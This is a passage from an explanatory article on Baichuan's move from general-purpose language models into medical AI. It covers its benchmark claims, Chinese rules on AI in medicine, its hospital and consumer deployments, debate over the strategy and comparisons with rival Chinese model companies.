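All of these results come from the company. Outside researchers also test Chinese medical models. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (2026) uses a Chinese set of tests called MedBench, and Wang, Yang and Guo compare models on common and rare diseases in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*. Neither study replicates Baichuan's tests. Outsiders could rerun HealthBench on M2 and M3, since the models and the test are public. SCAN-bench is harder to check because, when Baichuan published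 M3, it said it would release the benchmark later.

### What Chinese rules leave to the doctor

Chinese rules allow AI to assist a doctor but not to replace one. The Physicians Law, in force since March 2022, requires doctors to examine patients personally before treating them or signing medical certificates. The National Health Commission's 2022 rules on supervising online medicine bar AI software from replacing the doctor in an online consultation. They also require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription and forbid automatic prescriptions by AI. Measures from 2018 also limit online treatment to follow-up visits for certain common and chronic diseases.

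However, the government is keen on AI as an assistant. In November 2025, the commission and other ministries issued a plan to bring AI support for diagnosis and treatment to nearly all primary care by 2030.

Baichuan's effort at "building doctors" has so far produced assistants, which fits this division of labour. The gout case ends with a referral, as it would have to for a new patient online. *Baichuan-M4* uses "clinical-grade" in its subtitle but defines the term as ready for use under a physician's supervision. That definition excludes autonomous diagnosis and prescribing, and it does not imply approval as a medical device.

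### In hospitals and on phones

The best-known of these assistants is the AI paediatrician at Beijing Children's Hospital, which gives its opinion alongside a panel of specialists in consultations on difficult cases. According to press reports, many of its plans agreed 95% with the panel's. That would be impressive for difficult cases, but the figure does not come from a published study. To judge it, readers would need to know how many cases it covers, who decided what counted as agreement, whether the AI worked from notes that already reflected the specialists' thinking, and whether the plans differed on important decisions or only on routine tests.

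Baichuan has also taken its paediatric AI to county hospitals in Hebei, the province around Beijing. These are a better test of the company's purpose than a leading children's hospital, because a county doctor may have nobody else to ask about a sick child. But without a colleague to consult, the doctor is also less able to notice when the AI is wrong, and the M4 team warns that the model may give unsuitable advice on medicines for children. Useful studies would measure whether county hospitals miss fewer serious illnesses and send fewer children to Beijing unnecessarily, which the AI's agreement with experts cannot show.

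The company's hospital work also covers cancer, and in November 2026 it expanded to a provincial platform in Shandong, which has about 100 million people. A deployment that large could provide the missing evidence if Baichuan or the province published how often doctors accept or correct the AI's suggestions and what happens to the patients.

In May 2026 Baichuan made the technology available to the public through Baixiaoyi, an "AI family doctor" offered as an app and a WeChat bot. Many of M4's abilities suit such a product, including remembering a patient's history, following up on a medicine and advising when to see a doctor. But the M4 paper also warns that the model may miss urgent conditions, and that nobody should delay seeking care on its advice alone. A hospital doctor can catch such a mistake, but a user at home may act on it before consulting a doctor.

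The same difference affects how the models improve. The M4 team collects failures from real use, including users' follow-up questions and physicians' corrections, and turns them into training material after experts check them. A consumer app will produce many follow-up questions but probably few corrections from physicians, and a user whom the app has wrongly reassured may have no reason to ask another question.

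## Strategy or retreat: how the press, investors and former staff judge the turn

Those who have written about Baichuan disagree about why Wang moved the company into medicine and how much it lost by leaving general-purpose models shortly before its rivals began to make serious money from them. Few doubt that AI could be valuable in medicine.

### Did Baichuan have to leave the race?

On the harshest reading, Wang had little choice. One investor told the Chinese press that Baichuan had fallen behind in models and needed a new story to raise money. Bloomberg Law likewise described the April 2025 shift as a way to survive in a market that DeepSeek had transformed.

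Baichuan's cash reserves are the best evidence against this. The press reported that it had about 3 billion yuan (about US$410 million) in March 2025, so it was in no danger of running out of money soon. Outlets gave the same figure in January 2026, which is a little odd because the company must have spent money in those ten months. Either new income replaced what it spent or the outlets were repeating a round number.

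Whether 3 billion yuan was ample depends on what Wang meant to do with it. Zhipu's accounts give an idea of what it cost to keep competing in general-purpose models. The company, listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology, spent 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024 and 3.2 billion in 2025, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Baichuan's entire cash would not have covered the 2025 figure. A company of a few hundred people adapting other companies' free models could operate on the same sum for much longer. So Baichuan was not forced into medicine by a lack of cash, but it could not have stayed in general-purpose models for long without raising more.

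The investor's point about a funding story is weaker. Baichuan already had another way to raise money, because it was among the first Chinese model companies to prepare for a stock market listing. A former employee told TMTPost that a listing in 2025 or 2026 would have raised a considerable sum at a time when private investors were unwilling to pay ever higher prices. 达摩财经 reports that the co-founders opposed the turn partly because it would disrupt the path to a listing. If Wang hoped that medicine would attract investors, there is little sign yet that it has. Baichuan's last disclosed valuation is still the 20 billion yuan of July 2024, according to *大模型“六小虎”，现在都活得咋样？* (2026), a comparison of the six tigers by the technology outlet 数据猿.

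Wang's farewell letter of 2021 supports the view that the turn was strategic, and some investors valued medicine because the other tigers had left it open. Like Wang, Kai-Fu Lee doubted that start-ups should keep training ever larger models. He later disclosed that 01.AI had decided in May 2024 to stop training them, at about the time Wang was reconsidering Baichuan's direction. Lee reckoned that training a trillion-parameter model costs tens of millions of dollars in computing each time, and that a start-up can't outspend the giants. Yet in October 2024 he was still publicly promising never to abandon pre-training.

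### The case for coding

The co-founders also wanted Baichuan to change. Ru Liyun, the last to leave, argued that it should focus mainly on coding, TMTPost reports. Ru had publicly favoured Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, in early 2025, before coding tools took off. Coding then became the first big market for AI agents, and the rise in Zhipu's share price owed much to its models' coding ability.

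This criticism deserves more weight than most because Ru reportedly made it while Baichuan could still have acted on it. Wang partly conceded the point in a 2026 interview, crediting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with a deep understanding of the technology and saying that Claude had broken through in coding.

Wang defends the turn by arguing that a founder should look for a field where the company can be among the first winners, regardless of the profits elsewhere. He is thinking of Sogou, which reached search users through its typing program. TMTPost's columnist thinks the lesson is out of date. In the internet years, the columnist argues, the technology was mature and a company could win by understanding its users, but AI products are limited by the quality of the model, which depends largely on how much money the company has for computing.

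Several former employees called Wang "conservative", and some attributed this to the modest results of his ventures after Sogou. His reluctance to bet the company on pre-training supports that description, but it was less conservative to close the main source of revenue, over the objections of nearly all his co-founders, for a product that had yet to earn anything.

### Does the strongest model win in medicine?

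If hospitals choose the strongest model, as the columnist expects, then by turning away from general models Baichuan gave up what would have made it competitive in medicine. The company's answer is M4, which it claims makes fewer false statements than the leading general-purpose models (杨, 2026, *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4*). It puts M4's hallucination rate at 3.3%, compared with 3.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 6.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 9.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

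These are Baichuan's own figures, and its American rivals have since released stronger models. But among the three general-purpose models, all of them strong, the worst has more than twice the error rate of the best. General ability evidently doesn't determine a model's medical accuracy, which leaves room for specialised training.

Baichuan can also benefit from the strongest general model without owning it. It built M2 and M3 on Alibaba's free models, and when those improve, it can start its medical training from a better base. The columnist doesn't account for this. But every competitor can start from the same free models, and Baichuan has published much of its training method. To keep an advantage, it would need things that are harder to copy, such as doctors' corrections and access to hospitals.

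Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) may support the columnist's view. It reports that the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, far outperformed physicians on very hard cases. The version Microsoft described in 2025 coordinated general-purpose models, none of them trained specially for medicine. If the new one works the same way, general models can do well at diagnosis with the right system around them. But the main comparison is with physicians, so a hospital can't use it to judge whether a specialised model would do better still.

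### Did Baichuan out-earn Zhipu?

The belief that Wang gave up a winning position owes a lot to one former employee's very unlikely claim that Baichuan's 2024 revenue was far above Zhipu's. The audited accounts of Zhipu (Knowledge Atlas Technology) show revenue of 312.4 million yuan for that year, and nobody has put Baichuan's at much more than 100 million.

The claim could hold for online access to models alone, which earned Zhipu only 48.5 million yuan that year, and 数据猿 repeats it in this narrower form. But that comparison is fair only if Baichuan's 100 million yuan came entirely from online access. Banks often want a model on their own machines, and such installations earned Zhipu another 263.9 million yuan. A Baichuan employee comparing the two companies in the summer of 2024 may also have been right at the time, because Zhipu made 44.9 million yuan in the first half of that year.

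Online access was not a good business in 2024 either. Zhipu kept 1.6 million yuan of its 48.5 million in revenue, or 3.3%, after the direct costs of providing it. At that rate Baichuan would have kept about 3 million yuan of its 100 million, before paying for any research. The business Baichuan gave up was probably both growing and losing money, although 数据猿 describes it as growing rather than loss-making.

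Zhipu's income from online access did grow, however, reaching 190.4 million yuan in 2025 and 825 million in the first half of 2026. Baichuan may well have been ahead in this product, but it left before anyone could know that sales would grow so much.

### How the other tigers have done

数据猿 compared all six companies in November 2026. "Annualised" revenue in the table means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

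| Company | Main business now | Latest revenue | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Access to models, especially for coding | 954 million yuan, first half of 2026 | About HK$170 billion (US$22 billion) |
| MiniMax | Access to models, consumer apps | US$117 million, first half of 2026 | About HK$44 billion (US$5.6 billion) |
| Moonshot AI | Access to models, especially for coding | Over US$1 billion annualised, August 2026 | About US$50 billion |
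| StepFun | Models for phones and cars | About 1.2 billion yuan, by a press estimate | About US$10 billion |
| 01.AI | AI applications for businesses and governments | 250 million yuan, 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Baichuan | Medicine | Not disclosed | 20 billion yuan (US$2.8 billion), July 2024 |

The four companies that kept training general-purpose models are all worth more than Baichuan was at its last valuation. This counts against the view, held by many in the industry in 2024, that only the largest tech companies could afford to compete.

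Baichuan would not necessarily have been a fifth. Moonshot has raised over 37.6 billion yuan in total, more than twelve times Baichuan's reported cash, and Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025. Baichuan would have needed investors willing to cover losses on that scale and a successor to Baichuan 4 good enough to persuade them.

It was also hard to predict in the spring of 2025 which companies would succeed. Moonshot went 16 months without a new funding round, and the monthly users of its Kimi assistant fell from 21.65 million to 9.03 million during 2025. It recovered by training K2, a model with a trillion parameters, and giving it away, which attracted programmers around the world. Wang and Lee had declined to take this kind of risk. Moonshot succeeded, but one case is little evidence of how likely others were to do so by taking the same risk.

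Market values are an unreliable measure. Zhipu's passed HK$1 trillion in June 2026 after the company released a new coding model (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). It peaked at HK$1.33 trillion and by November had lost almost nine-tenths of that. In July, when TMTPost published its column on how Wang fell behind, Baichuan looked far worse next to Zhipu than it does now.

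Wang said in May 2026 that he could have stayed with general-purpose models but would not have been happier, and that even a glamorous listing would not have made him less anxious. The columnist suspects that he was consoling himself. He may have been, but his answer is a fair account of what he wants to do with his life, though less satisfying for investors and for staff who had been hoping for a listing.

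### Who would pay for an AI doctor

Besides selling service packages to hospitals, Baichuan hopes to earn money from patients and drug companies, according to the interviews that 达摩财经 summarised. Baixiaoyi would help patients decide on their care and then offer them paid services. Drug companies would pay for "digital companionship", in which an AI looks after patients during treatment to make the medicine work better.

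Patients may be the hardest customers to charge. *AI医疗：千亿赛道，谁在领跑？* (2026), a survey of the medical AI market by 定焦One, quotes an industry insider who says that consumers are still not very willing to pay. Baichuan's largest rivals can also afford to give advice away. Afu, the health assistant of Alibaba's affiliate Ant, has more than 30 million monthly users and answers over 10 million health questions a day. JD Health had revenue of 73.4 billion yuan in 2025, over 80% of it from selling medicines and health products. Its free advice can pay for itself by bringing in shoppers, but Baichuan has no shop. Baichuan also competes with Chunyu Doctor, in which Wang once invested.

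Wang replies that Afu is a general wellness product that makes money from its traffic by selling insurance and sending users to offline services. He wants Baichuan to profit from better technology, with a product that patients applaud and experts approve of. There may be room for such a product, since a neurosurgeon at a Beijing hospital told 定焦One that some health apps exaggerate minor complaints and give too little warning about serious ones. But patients can't easily tell good medical advice from bad, so a more accurate app won't necessarily win more users. Experts' approval would help only if patients heard about it and trusted it.

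Baichuan competes in the hospital market with Huawei and iFlytek, which have long experience selling to public institutions. ByteDance is putting about 6 billion yuan, twice Baichuan's reported cash, into a general hospital in Beijing that it wants to run on AI from the start.

Deng Jiang, who used to run Baichuan's finance business, has a new company that concentrates on hospitals and medical images, whereas Wang wants to build a complete AI doctor and reach patients directly. Current technology favours Deng's approach. An industry insider told 定焦One that AI works well on narrow, standardised tasks such as reading scans, but that no model can yet handle a whole consultation on its own. By June 2026 China had approved 134 AI products for medical images in its strictest class of medical device.

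But so many approvals also mean a crowded market, and investors in it have done poorly. Four medical AI companies tried to list around 2021. Only Airdoc (鹰瞳科技) succeeded, and its shares have since fallen from HK$75 to below HK$10.

Wang himself was doubtful about hospital systems in January 2026, but by the end of the year Baichuan was supplying one for the whole of Shandong province. On 27 November it signed an agreement with the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which runs M4 on its own machines as a base model for the province's medical AI platform. NetEase (2026) reports in *百川医疗增强大模型正式接入“山东省医疗健康人工智能服务平台”* that Baixiaoyi and a workstation for doctors will follow, for tasks from checking medical records to managing chronic disease. M4 had earlier ranked first for tracing medical evidence in a test that the centre developed with Shandong University and others. This is a rare good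 result from outside Baichuan, though the testers have since become its partners.

The report gives no price. If Shandong is paying, this is a private installation for an institution, much like the work Baichuan's finance group did for banks. But here, doctors across the province could, in principle, show Baichuan where its medical model fails.

### Nia Teams and the listing plan

Nia Teams, the office product that Baichuan was testing in July 2026, is harder to reconcile with a promise to concentrate on medicine. According to ITBear, colleagues and AI agents work together in a shared chat. When a user asks for a change to a website, one agent writes, tests and submits the code, and a second agent reviews it. A person only has to confirm the request and approve the result. The agents can also draft documents, make slides and write weekly reports on a schedule.

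None of this is medical, and much of it is coding, the field Ru had urged Wang to pursue. News of the test came out the same month Ru left. Baichuan would also be entering another crowded market. It has no current general-purpose model of its own, so it would presumably have to run the agents on someone else's.

Nia Teams may be less of a departure from medical AI than it looks. Baichuan has not announced a public launch or a price, and only approved users can log in. The projects in the test version, which include redesigning a web page and improving phone notifications, are everyday work for an app developer, so the product could easily have begun as a tool for Baichuan's own staff. Baichuan would break its promise to focus if it gave Nia Teams a sales force and a development team, because the company now has fewer than 200 employees, by 数据猿's count, and Wang himself blamed its early trouble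 on having too many lines of business.

A second product might help Baichuan list on the stock market, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027. 01.AI, which hopes to apply for a Hong Kong listing the same year, can point to fast-growing orders, but Baichuan has published no figures for its medical revenue. Investors are still backing medical AI. SenseTime's medical subsidiary raised over US$100 million in July 2026 at a valuation above 10 billion yuan. To list, though, Baichuan would have to publish audited accounts, including its revenue for 2024 and what hospitals and patients have paid it since.
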